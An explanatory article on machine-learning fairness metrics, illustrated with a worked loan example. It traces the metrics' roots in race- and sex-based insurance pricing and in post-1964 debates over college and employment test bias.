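# Where machine-learning fairness metrics come from and what values they carry

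## Fairness metrics and the question of neutrality

A fairness metric is a formula for judging whether a system that makes predictions about people treats them fairly. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job, need care or face arrest again. Most fairness metrics compare a system's results across groups that differ in a trait such as race or sex, called the protected attribute. Many such metrics exist, and a system often passes one and fails another on the same data.

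Formulas have a reputation for neutrality that matters in practice. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells a judge it has "mathematically proven" its algorithm fair, although the algorithm meets only one of the three main definitions of fairness. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, report hearing from colleagues and peer reviewers that mathematical correctness matters far more than societal considerations in the design of a fairness measure, and that societal considerations are not computer scientists' job. They strongly disagree, as do Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), who hold in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that any definition of fairness puts social goals into mathematical form. Writers who take this view call the metrics value-laden, meaning that their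 content, choice or use depends on a judgment about what is good, owed or important. Either position is hard to assess without knowing what the formulas compute.

### From score to decision

When a lender decides on a loan, it cannot know whether the applicant will repay, so it predicts. Repayment, as recorded in the data, is the target variable, the outcome the system predicts. A program learns from past borrowers which characteristics went along with repayment, and it gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of repaying. The lender then sets a decision threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, maps most automated decisions about people onto this sequence.

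The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) show in *Fairness and Machine Learning* that a decision maker who considers both kinds equally bad should set the threshold at one half. But a lender usually loses many times more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. If it loses six times as much, the ratio Barocas and colleagues use for illustration, a loan to someone who will repay with probability p has an expected return of p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 6/7, or about 86%.

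Suppose a lender has 200 applicants, 100 each from groups A and B. In group A, 60 would repay a loan. The lender approves 60 applicants, and 48 of those repay. In group B, 30 would repay. The lender approves 30, and 24 of those repay. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome being predicted, here repayment, so the base rates are 60% for A and 30% for B. Sorting applicants by the lender's decision and by whether they would repay gives a table of four cells for each group, which statisticians call a confusion table.

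| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false positives) | 60 |
| Group A, refused | 12 (false negatives) | 28 (true negatives) | 40 |
| Group B, approved | 24 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) | 30 |
| Group B, refused | 6 (false negatives) | 64 (true negatives) | 70 |

A false positive is someone who gets the loan and defaults, and a false negative is someone the lender turns away who would have repaid. "Positive" only marks the label coded as 1, which here means approval and repayment. Systems that predict default or crime often code the bad outcome as 1 instead, which swaps the two kinds of error. Barocas and colleagues call this a frequent source of confusion.

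A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It has to extrapolate from the people it approved or assume that its past refusals were right, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that both can go wrong. The lender can count its approvals and the repayments among the people it approved, but it can only estimate rates that depend on the number of would-be repayers in the whole group.

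### The group metrics

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) notes that group metrics still often come from the cells of this table, and that conditions requiring equality between groups remain the most common kind. In the formulas below, G is the applicant's group, D the decision (1 for approval), Y the outcome (1 for repayment) and S the score. The expression P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that an applicant in group A is approved.

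Demographic parity holds when the groups have equal selection rates, the selection rate being the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which compares approval rates without factoring in repayment.

Equal opportunity brings it in. The condition is that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group, which is to say equal true positive rates:

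P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The lender approves 48 of the 60 applicants in group A who would repay, and 24 of the 30 applicants in group B who would repay. Both rates are 80%, so the decisions satisfy equal opportunity.

Equalized odds adds a matching condition for the people who would not repay, equal false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

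The lender approves 12 of the 40 non-repayers in group A (30%) but 6 of the 70 in group B (8.6%). Its decisions therefore violate equalized odds, although they still satisfy equal opportunity, the weaker requirement it includes.

Predictive parity turns the question round. It starts from the people the lender approved and compares how many of them repay:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

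That is 48 of 60 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B, 80% each time, so predictive parity holds. (That the figure matches the true positive rate is an accident of the example, in which the lender approves exactly as many people as would repay.)

Calibration within groups concerns the score itself, before anyone applies a threshold. A given score has to correspond to the same observed frequency of repayment in every group, and in the strict version that frequency equals the score:

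P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

Suppose the lender's score takes only three values: 0.8 for all approved applicants, 0.3 for refused applicants in group A, and 6/70, or about 0.09, for refused applicants in group B. Each value matches the share who would repay, so the score is calibrated. Turning the score into a decision with a cutoff of 0.5 loses some of that information. Approved applicants in either group still have an 80% chance of repaying, but refused applicants have a 30% chance in group A and under 9% in group B. Barocas and colleagues observe that a threshold typically destroys calibration in this way.

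They also point out that calibration guarantees little. A lender that knew only each group's repayment rate could give every member of group A a score of 0.6 and every member of group B a score of 0.3, and the scores would be calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

Two other metrics apply to individuals rather than group rates. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar treatment. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would be the same if their protected attribute were different.

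### Four claims about values

People who say that fairness metrics carry values may mean that a metric arose in a political dispute, that its content presupposes a value, that choosing it over another metric requires a value judgment, or that applying it does. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The evidence for the claim about origins is good. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace much of the early work to the United States Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which many people asked whether educational and employment tests discriminated in ways the new law forbade. Testing researchers wrote several of the formulas given above between 1966 and 1976.

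But a metric's origin does not by itself establish any of the other three claims. Judging an idea by its origin is the genetic fallacy, whether the aim is to defend the idea or to discredit it. The curve that plots true positive rates against false positive rates came from signal processing, but that does not mean equal opportunity expresses the moral outlook of signal engineers. Calibration is a clearer example, since Barocas and colleagues show that ordinary machine learning often produces it, at least roughly, without anyone trying to be fair. History can suggest where to look for a value in a formula, but one has to examine the formula and its use to find out whether the value is there.

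In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, the philosopher Zina Ward draws a related distinction between the values that justify a scientific choice, those that motivate it, those that cause it and those it affects. Ward argues that some disputes persist only because the two sides mean different things by "value-laden". Ward gives the example of a 2015 policy of the US National Institutes of Health that encouraged researchers to break down their data by sex. A scientist who complies without thinking about equality still makes a choice that someone else's concern for equality brought about. Much the same is true of a bank analyst who reports a gap in selection rates because the compliance form has a field for it.

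The claim about content is harder to establish. In 1976 the testing researcher Robert Linn wrote that "values are implicit in the models", a remark Hutchinson and Mitchell revive. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) tries to identify those values. It rebuilds each standard group metric from four choices: how to measure a decision's benefit or harm to the person affected, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim to the benefit, and what pattern of distribution counts as just. For loans to men and women, equal opportunity then assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone who gets one, that only people who would repay have a claim to it, and that what happens to the others does not matter. It also makes equal rates the goal even if reaching them leaves both sexes worse off. Demographic parity, on the same reading,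 gives every applicant an equal claim.

*Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities* (2021) disputes the assumption that a favourable prediction is always good for the person, since a loan harms a borrower who goes on to default. In the example, the comparison between the groups depends on how large that harm is. Suppose an approval is worth 1 to someone who repays and −1 to someone who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. Group A then gains 48 − 12 = 36 in total, twice group B's 24 − 6 = 18. If a default is instead worth −4, both totals are 0 (48 − 48 and 24 − 24), and the 30-point gap in approvals no longer looks like an advantage for either group. The confusion table does not show which value is right for a default.

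Still, the equation for equal opportunity only sets two groups' true positive rates equal, without implying that defaulters have no claim to a loan. The commitments that Baumann and colleagues list arise when someone claims that fairness consists in this equality. A lender may compare the rates just to find out whether its model works badly for one group and needs better data, and that use commits it to much less. How much room this leaves for a neutral metric is contested.

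The claim about choice has the simplest argument behind it. An auditor who uses predictive parity passes the lender in the example, and an auditor who uses demographic parity fails it, though both work from the same table and neither makes an arithmetic mistake. The lender can't easily satisfy both metrics, because approving 60% of group B would mean lending to 60 people, of whom at most 30 would repay. Equalized odds is also hard to combine with predictive parity. If the lender raised group B's false positive rate to 30% without changing its true positives, it would approve 21 non-repayers instead of 6, and repayment among the approved would drop to 24 in 45, or 53%. After the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a criminal risk score, researchers proved that some of these conflicts are unavoidable. So, as *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) puts it, the hard choices between metrics have to come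 before the technical work.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the choice of metric depends partly on whose position one takes. Metrics that group people by what they actually do, like equal opportunity, fit the applicants' viewpoint, while metrics that group them by the decision, like predictive parity, fit that of the lender, who knows only the prediction when deciding. The choice also depends on beliefs about facts. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) show that different approaches to fairness need different assumptions about how the recorded data relate to the relevant traits, which nobody can observe. Someone who thinks the repayment records understate group B's reliability has a reason to prefer demographic parity that someone who trusts the records lacks. Better evidence might bring those two closer together, but it would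 not help two people who agree about the records and disagree about what the lender owes to applicants who are unlikely to repay.

People choose different metrics in practice. In the study *I think this is fair* (2025), participants picked counterfactual fairness 31 times, more than any other metric, and equal opportunity 20 times, whereas AI experts often use group metrics such as demographic parity, which are easier to implement and familiar from legal and compliance work. This difference is weak evidence about values, because convenience explains some of it. Barocas and colleagues make a similar point about researchers' preference for demographic parity, which is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. In Ward's terms, a choice made for convenience may have no moral motive. The choice still affects who gets a loan, and a lender that applies the metric to real applicants owes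 them a better reason than ease of computation.

Even when everyone agrees on a metric, applying it requires further decisions. One is which groups to compare. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), participants designed 47 criteria for a credit system, and one participant used the standard equal opportunity metric with "unskilled" workers as the protected group. The formula works as well for that group as for groups defined by race or sex. Another decision is who counts as an applicant. If the bank's advertising deterred half of group B from applying, and those people were typical of the group, the lender would approve 15 of 50 instead of 30 of 100, and every rate would stay the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that how to state a gap is also a decision. Selection rates of 60% and 30% differ by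 30 points and have a ratio of 0.5. The corresponding refusal rates, 40% and 70%, also differ by 30 points, but their ratio is 0.57.

The target used to compute a metric can also differ from what it is meant to measure. In the US Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, the outcome standing in for "would repay" is whether a person fell 90 days behind on at least one account, or acquired a public record item or a new collection agency account. A borrower who pays in full four months late therefore counts as having failed to repay. Baumann recounts how a widely used medical algorithm took health costs as a stand-in for health needs and so favoured white patients over Black patients. A fairness metric computed on such a target would contain the same error.

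The threshold can determine whether a metric holds. In the example with the three-value score, a public lender that cares more about reaching borrowers than about avoiding losses might set its threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.5. All 100 applicants in group A would then get loans, while group B would still get 30. The true positive rate would rise to 100% in group A and stay at 80% in group B. Repayment among approved applicants would fall to 60% in group A and stay at 80% in group B. Equal opportunity and predictive parity, which both held at 0.5, would now fail, even though the score has not changed. A lender that loses six times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan would set its threshold at 0.86 and refuse all 200 applicants. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds would then hold because all the rates they compare would be zero in both groups.

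## Insurance pricing and the idea of actuarial fairness, 1881 to 1983

Unlike the lender in the loan example, who could only approve or refuse, an insurer can usually accept a customer at some price. Disputes about fairness in insurance have therefore mostly been about what different people should pay. By 1884, American legislators were already arguing over whether insurers should be allowed to charge people more because of death rates in their racial group.

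### Race-based life insurance

In 1875 the insurer Prudential began selling small life policies to American workers, who paid an agent a few cents a week at the door, mainly to be sure of a decent burial. At first Black and white customers paid the same. In March 1881 the company's secretary, John Dryden, told its agents that Black adults would now get a third less cover for the same weekly premium, which raised their price per dollar of cover by half, and that premiums for Black children would rise to five cents. He cited "excessive mortality". *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates* (Heen, 2009) adds that Metropolitan Life, a competitor that had stopped insuring Black people, accepted them again later that year but gave them two-thirds of the benefits it gave white customers.

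Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts House of Representatives, introduced a bill in 1884 to ban such pricing. *A Simple Act of Justice* (Katzenstein, 2019), a conference draft, reconstructs the debate from newspaper reports. Representative Williams, who chaired the insurance committee and opposed the bill, cited death rates from southern cities. In Richmond, Virginia, they were 41.6 per thousand for Black residents and 15.6 for white residents. Chappelle answered that no statistics had yet shown that Black people in Massachusetts died younger than white people. He said southern figures were a bad guide to the future because Black southerners had been working for themselves for only 20 years. *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (Ochigame, 2020) follows the historian Dan Bouk in crediting the bill's success to this appeal to what Black Americans could become.

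The new law barred insurers from charging Black customers higher premiums or paying out less on their policies. It also entitled a rejected Black applicant to a doctor's certificate stating that the company had refused because of health, not color. The ban on unequal premiums was still in force in February 2026 as the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 122*.

Chappelle had won, but largely on a question of fact. Katzenstein points out that the bill's supporters denied that race predicted early death, without disputing that people likely to die early should pay more. The statute makes a similar concession in a clause that compares a Black customer with white customers of the same age, sex, health and "prospect of longevity". The argument that insurers, like inns, schools and public transport, ought to serve everyone on the same terms would hold whatever the mortality tables showed. T.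 McCants Stewart, a Black lawyer and campaigner, came close to making it in 1890 when he discussed insurance alongside those other services.

John Tarbox, the state's insurance commissioner, thought the law unjust. He argued that if a company has to insure a shorter-lived class and a longer-lived class on the same terms, the longer-lived class bears a disproportionate part of the cost. He therefore considered race-based premiums a "proper distinction".

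Insurers got around the Massachusetts ban on unequal prices by avoiding Black customers, since the state could not make a company seek business. Metropolitan and most of its competitors told their agents not to solicit Black customers in states with such bans, and Prudential stopped soliciting them anywhere. In 1896 Prudential's statistician, Frederick Hoffman, published a book that blamed higher Black mortality on innate racial traits, although his later work tied diseases in the general population to social and environmental conditions. Metropolitan went back to equal premiums in 1894, returned to separate plans in 1907, and ended them for new policies only in 1948. Bouk, in *The Requirements of Risk*, counts six state bans before 1900 and calls them a shallow victory, because the insurers' idea that different risks require different treatment survived.

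### Pricing by risk and pricing by pool

Tarbox's complaint is an early statement of what insurers came to call actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay for their own risk. As a formula, the premium equals the expected loss given the rating variables, which are the facts about a customer that the insurer uses to set the price:

π(x) = E[L | X = x]

Here L is the amount the insurer will pay out, X stands for the rating variables, and π(x) is the premium for a customer with characteristics x, before the insurer adds expenses and profit. In *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, Heras, Pradier and Teira give the example of a policy that pays 50 with probability 0.18, 100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise nothing. Its fair premium is 0.18 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.

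Now take two groups of 1,000 people, all of whom buy a policy that pays $10,000 if they die within the year.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 20 |
| Expected claims | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Premium, priced by risk | $100 | $200 |
| Premium, pooled | $150 | $150 |

Either way the insurer collects $300,000, which is what it expects to pay out. With the pooled price, each member of group A pays $50 more than their expected cost and each member of group B pays $50 less. Insurers call this transfer a cross-subsidy. Supporters call the principle behind it solidarity, meaning that everyone contributes equally whatever their risk.

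Fröhlich and Williamson (2023), in *Insights From Insurance for Fair Machine Learning*, link actuarial fairness to calibration and solidarity to demographic parity. Dividing each premium by the $10,000 payout gives a score that estimates the probability of death. Pricing by risk gives scores of 0.01 and 0.02, which equal the two groups' death rates, so the scores are calibrated within groups. The pooled price gives everyone a score of 0.015, which matches the death rate of all 2,000 people together but not that of either group. Because both groups get the same score, the pooled price satisfies demographic parity when that criterion is applied to prices instead of approvals.

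Neither match is exact. Suppose half of each group smokes, and smokers are three times as likely to die as non-smokers in the same group. The risk of death is then 0.5% for non-smokers and 1.5% for smokers in group A, and 1% and 3% in group B. If an insurer ignores smoking and charges group A $100 and group B $200, its scores are still calibrated for both groups, but a non-smoker in group A pays twice their expected cost. Anyone who believes in actuarial fairness will want the formula to include smoking, and then anything else that predicts death. Unlike calibration, actuarial fairness therefore leads to ever smaller groups.

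Demographic parity also requires less than solidarity does. If the insurer charged smokers $225 and non-smokers $75 in both group A and group B, the two groups would face identical prices, but smokers would pay three times as much as non-smokers. Equal prices also do not guarantee equal access, as Black customers found after 1884.

A prediction also doesn't determine a price. An insurer could keep calibrated estimates for each group, use them to set aside the right amount of money, and still charge everyone $150. Actuarial fairness adds to calibration the claim that the price should follow the estimate, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

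### Redlining, sex-based rates and the Supreme Court

In the 1960s, a survey for the federal government found that many financial institutions refused to serve mostly Black neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining. By the late 1970s, feminist groups were also attacking insurers' use of sex. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) cites Caley Horan's history of the industry, which reports that training manuals of the time described women as unreliable and incapable of making financial decisions. The manuals were written for underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and on what terms. Opponents of sex-based car insurance pricing also made a statistical argument. They said women cost insurers less because they drove less, so insurers should charge by mileage instead of by sex. Like Chappelle, they accepted pricing by risk but objected to the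 variable insurers used to predict it.

According to Ochigame, who also relies on Horan, insurers responded with an advertising campaign to promote the idea of actuarial fairness and persuade Americans that sorting customers by risk was inherently fair, unlike the discrimination that the Civil Rights Act had outlawed. They presented fairness as a complex technical matter that activists could not understand.

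The Supreme Court ruled twice on whether employers' pension plans could treat men and women differently because of average lifespan. Women live longer than men on average, so the same monthly pension costs more to provide for women as a group. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer had required women to contribute almost 15% more than men for the same monthly pension. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), men and women contributed the same amount, but women got smaller monthly payments. The Court held that both arrangements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids sex discrimination in employment.

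The Court accepted that women as a class live longer than men, but reasoned that the statute protects individuals. It wrote in *Norris* that "even a true generalization about class cannot justify class-based treatment". Many women die earlier than the average man, and a woman in Los Angeles who died soon after retiring had paid extra for years of pension she never drew.

In *Manhart* the Court also answered the complaint that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. It said that group insurance always involves such subsidies, since healthy members help pay for the less healthy and unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married ones. It added that actuaries could also find lifespan differences between races, and that Congress had ruled out classifying employees by race as well as by sex.

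The argument about individuals would also count against pricing by age or smoking, since these too place a person in a class, and no insurer knows when a particular customer will die. The Court did not need a general theory of insurance, because Congress had already chosen which traits to forbid. But Barry and Charpentier report a worry, found in Horan and the legal scholar Jonathan Simon, that the emphasis on individuals helped weaken solidarity. Once people accept that everyone has an individual risk, the obvious next step is to look for a price that matches it.

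The rulings applied only to employers. To change the price of policies that people buy for themselves, campaigners needed Congress to require unisex rates, and by the early 1980s they had lost. Bunker's *Industry Warriors* (2014) attributes the failure of this and similar campaigns to insurers' success in framing underwriting as a strictly economic matter, best left to companies and the market. The European Union banned sex as a pricing variable in all lines of insurance in 2012. *Gendered Market Devices* (2024) notes that this leaves the United States as an international anomaly.

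### A technical principle or a political defence

Ochigame reads the campaign for actuarial fairness as a political defence that insurers presented as a technical matter. Insurers treated discrimination only as inaccurate prediction, and so avoided the question of whether private companies should sort people by risk at all.

The industry's own record gives this reading some support. Heen reports that among Metropolitan policyholders aged 35 to 44, from 1911 to 1916, white men's death rate was more than 72% above white women's, while Black men's was 20% above white men's. At younger ages the racial gap was the larger of the two. Yet the companies that sold these small policies priced by race and not by sex. A company that wanted everyone to pay for their own risk would have charged white men more than white women, so the choice of variables is hard to explain by mortality alone. On the related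 question of access to insurance, Glenn argues in *The Shifting Rhetoric of Insurance Denial* that regulators watch the actuarial tables, while companies do much of their excluding through subjective underwriting guidelines.

Still, the insurers' case needs an answer on its merits. Part of it is Tarbox's objection to cross-subsidy, that a member of group A should not have to pay $50 a year toward insuring group B.

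Whether it is fair to charge people more for a higher risk depends largely on where the risk comes from. Much of the excess mortality among Black Americans in 1881 was a legacy of slavery, and higher premiums made its victims pay for it. Fröhlich and Williamson observe that life insurers did not widely charge smokers more until the 1980s, although smoking, unlike the legacy of slavery, seems to be a choice, and its effect on lifespan was already known in the 1960s. They conclude that calling a risk controllable is partly a judgment about what one may fairly expect of people. Giving up smoking or moving away from an earthquake zone is harder for some people than for others.

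American debates over credit scores in insurance involved a similar judgment. The scores predict claims, which insurers explained by saying that people with good credit are careful. Barry and Charpentier describe hearings at which public representatives replied that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have an accident. Policymakers were less willing to let insurers charge people more for having little money than for being careless, even though the correlation was the same under either explanation.

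The insurers' other argument, adverse selection, does not depend on what anyone deserves. Suppose one company charges everyone $150 and a competitor offers group A a price of $110. Group A switches to the competitor, leaving the first company with 1,000 customers who cost $200 each and pay $150 each. It loses $50,000 a year until it raises its price to $200. Competition breaks up the pool even if the first company wants to keep it.

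But the competitor can't make this offer if the law forbids every insurer to use the variable. Members of group A may still decide that $150 is too much and go without cover, and how many do so is an empirical question. The history of life insurance suggests that pools can survive some members leaving. In the early 1960s the industry replaced its separate mortality tables for Black and white customers with a single one, although death rates had still differed significantly over the previous decade. Falling mortality in both groups probably helped, because, as Heen explains, it allowed companies to equalize rates while cutting them for everyone.

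Gale, Logue and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Discrimination in Life Insurance*, compared states with strong and weak laws against discrimination in life insurance. Coverage was about 3 percentage points lower where the laws were strong, which seems to support the insurers' argument, but the study presents some evidence that stricter regulation in general accounts for the gap. It also found that strong laws did not change how likely Black people were to buy cover relative to white people. So adverse selection explains why competing insurers price by risk when the law lets them, but it is a weaker argument against a ban that applies to all insurers, and it does not show that risk-based prices are fair.

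Actuarial fairness is far older than the 1970s, which also complicates Ochigame's account. Heras and colleagues trace it to a principle they call equality in risk. The sixteenth-century theologian Domingo de Soto held that partners in an uncertain venture should share its gains and losses in proportion to the risks they took. By the late seventeenth century there were two versions of the idea. The French jurist Jean Domat considered a bargain about an uncertain event fair if both sides were equally ignorant of the outcome. The astronomer Edmund Halley, who published a mortality table in 1693, based the fair price of a life annuity on recorded deaths.

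Halley's version became harder to apply as the tables multiplied. In the tables that Heras and colleagues compare, life expectancy at age 6 ranges from 19 to 48 years, and the resulting prices of an annuity on a six-year-old differ by up to 80%. Part of the difficulty is what philosophers call the reference class problem. A person belongs to many classes, by age, health, town and so on, and each class has its own death rate. The data do not determine which of these rates is the person's "own" risk.

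Heras and colleagues conjecture that companies in Britain and the United States later revived Halley's version as a marketing tool, once they were converging on shared tables. British companies did not converge until the 1880s. If the conjecture is right, Ochigame is right about how the idea was used but dates that use almost a century too late. A later paper, *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness* (Heras, Pradier and Teira, 2024), defends something close to Domat's view for the present day. It holds that the fair price is whatever the two parties agree on when they are equally uncertain about the insured event. That standard is awkward for a company that knows much more about its customers' risks than they do.

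### Pricing with machine learning

Machine learning could widen that gap in knowledge. It lets insurers use many more variables, and sensors in cars can record how a customer drives. Barry and Charpentier (2022) found that pricing models had not yet changed much and that new products had rarely got beyond pilots, but they saw a bigger change in the idea of fairness. An insurer with driving data can say that each customer pays for their own behavior rather than the average of a group, which sounds like an answer to the objection in *Norris*.

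Fröhlich and Williamson object that a model still prices drivers by class, because it uses the records of other drivers who resemble them, and that customers can no longer see who is in their class. Finer pricing also raises premiums for the people with the highest predicted risk, some of whom will not be able to afford cover.

Massachusetts's 1884 remedy of leaving out the protected attribute does less in this setting, because other variables carry much of the same information. Barry and Charpentier describe the dilemma this creates when the attribute is sex. Suppose an insurer charges $200 for high mileage and $100 for low mileage, and 60% of men but 40% of women have high mileage. Men then pay $160 on average and women $140, although the insurer never asks about sex. It could bring both averages to $150 by taking $10 off every man's premium and adding $10 to every woman's. But then a woman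 with low mileage would pay $110 and a man with the same mileage $90. The European ban rules out this correction because it would use sex to set the price.

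## College and job tests after the Civil Rights Act, 1964 to 1976

A college or employer with more applicants than places must reject some of them, whereas an insurer can accept a high-risk customer and charge more. American colleges and employers made many of these decisions with standardized tests, on which Black applicants scored lower on average than white applicants. These score gaps became a legal issue under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade racial discrimination by institutions that received federal money, including universities (Title VI), and in employment (Title VII).

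The Act let employers act on "any professionally developed ability test" unless they designed, intended or used it to discriminate, but it did not explain how to identify such a test. *Fair Employment Implication for HRD The Case of Washington vs Davis*, a trade article for company trainers, traces the search for a definition of illegal selection to this clause.

Leon Myart, a Black applicant for a job at the electronics company Motorola, took a five-minute screening test. As Hutchinson and Mitchell recount, an examiner for the Illinois fair employment commission found in 1964 that Motorola had discriminated and that the test made no allowance for applicants from deprived backgrounds. The Illinois Supreme Court later found that Myart had passed the test, so it declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

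In 1969 the newly formed Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardized tests, which it said served to deny Black people economic opportunities. Defenders of testing worried that interviews and other replacements would leave more room for prejudice. They could point to the college entrance essay, which grew out of covert attempts by Ivy League universities to admit fewer Jewish students, who were doing well on the entrance exams. Both sides needed a way to distinguish tests that treated a group unfairly from tests that recorded a real difference in preparation.

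### Same score, same prediction

The industrial psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination exists when people who are equally likely to succeed in a job are not equally likely to get it. He thought illegal discrimination was largely an ethical matter, but that "the fulfillment of ethical responsibility begins with technical competence". Applying his definition was technically difficult because an employer can see whether someone it hired succeeded, but not how likely that person was to succeed beforehand. It has to estimate that probability with a model, which may be wrong about some groups.

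Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, defined bias in a way researchers could check. T. Anne Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT). Colleges used the SAT to predict students' grades, usually with a regression line, the straight line that best predicts grades from scores. Cleary called a test biased against a group if the line consistently predicted lower grades than the group's members earned.

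Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for everyone who scores 500. If Black students with that score go on to average 2.7, and the same happens at other scores, the test is biased against them. If they average 2.3, it is biased in their favor. A test that is unbiased for both groups satisfies

E[Y | S = s, G = A] = E[Y | S = s, G = B], for every score s

where Y is now a student's later grade average and S the test score. The groups may have very different average scores, as long as a given score predicts the same grades in each.

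Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three integrated colleges. She identified Black students from admissions records, an NAACP list and class photographs. At two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the regression lines for Black and white students. At the third, the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favor. In *Test Bias* (1971), Temp extended the study to 13 institutions, focusing on whether an equation suited to white students would underpredict Black students' grades. In 1973, Nancy Cole reviewed the studies by Cleary, Temp and a third researcher and reported that such underprediction was very rare.

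These results disappointed people who had expected to find bias against Black students, but they are reliable only if the grades are. If professors marked Black students down, or if a hostile campus hurt their work, their grades would understate what they could do, and an accurate test would appear to overpredict. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise this possibility, suggesting that the SAT may be biased but less so than college grades. Cleary's method cannot rule this out, because it uses grades as the standard for judging the test.

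### Thorndike's proportional rule

In 1971 the educational psychologist Robert L. Thorndike objected that Cleary's definition looked at the wrong thing. He thought that fairness depended on how an institution used the scores, and in particular on where it set the qualifying mark. His rule was that each group's selection rate should be proportional to the share of the group that would succeed. If 50% of group A and 80% of group B would do well in a job, the employer should hire from the two groups at rates in the ratio 50 to 80:

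P(D = 1 | G = A) / P(Y = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(Y = 1 | G = B)

Here Y = 1 means the person performs acceptably. The lender in the earlier loan example passes because it approves exactly as many people in each group as would repay.

Thorndike noticed that an imperfect test can exaggerate a real difference between groups. Suppose two groups differ by half a standard deviation in job performance but by a full standard deviation on the test, which can easily happen when the test is a weak predictor. The test may still be unbiased in Cleary's sense, but a single cutoff will reject many more members of the lower-scoring group than the difference in performance would justify.

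His own rule has an obvious gap because it doesn't take the test's accuracy into account. The lender would still pass if it picked 60 people from group A and 30 from group B by lottery. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* points out that a suitable choice of "acceptable" performance can also make any gap in selection rates consistent with the rule. With normal distributions and the half-deviation gap in performance, the lower group's success rate is 62% of the higher group's if "acceptable" means the higher group's average, and 42% if it means one standard deviation above that. An employer could therefore hire fewer people from the lower group and still satisfy the rule by raising its definition of success.

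The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed a different rule the same year. They pointed out that two groups can share a regression line while one group's results scatter more widely around it. The line then gives the right average for both groups but doesn't show that their chances of failing differ. Their rule sets each group's cutoff so that the last person admitted has the same probability of success in either group. An employer willing to accept a 30% risk of failure would hire everyone with at least a 70% chance of success. This is close to Guion's definition, with the employer choosing the level of risk.

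### Darlington's four correlations

Richard Darlington's 1971 article put the competing ideas into one notation, which made it possible to prove that they conflict. He expressed each as a condition on the correlation between group membership and test score. Write r(G,S) for that correlation, r(G,Y) for the correlation between group and later performance, and r(S,Y) for the correlation between test score and later performance. His four conditions were:

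- Cleary's condition: r(G,S) = r(G,Y) / r(S,Y)
- Thorndike's condition: r(G,S) = r(G,Y)
- No direct effect: r(G,S) = r(G,Y) × r(S,Y)
- Zero correlation: r(G,S) = 0

The no-direct-effect condition comes from treating the test score as a result of a person's ability. Among people who perform equally well, group membership should therefore not help predict their scores. Darlington called the zero-correlation condition "starkly simple" and discussed it only briefly.

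In his example, the correlation between group and performance is 0.2. The table shows the correlation between group and test score that each condition allows, for tests of different quality.

| Correlation of test with performance | Cleary | Thorndike | No direct effect | Zero correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

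If a test satisfies both Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions, then r(G,Y) / r(S,Y) = r(G,Y). This is possible only if the test predicts performance perfectly (r(S,Y) = 1) or the groups perform equally well (r(G,Y) = 0). The same two exceptions apply to the no-direct-effect condition. No real test predicts perfectly, and people were arguing about tests because the groups' results differed. So a disputed test that was fair by one definition had to be unfair by the others. The theorems that followed the COMPAS dispute in 2016 similarly show that some definitions of fairness conflict except in special cases.

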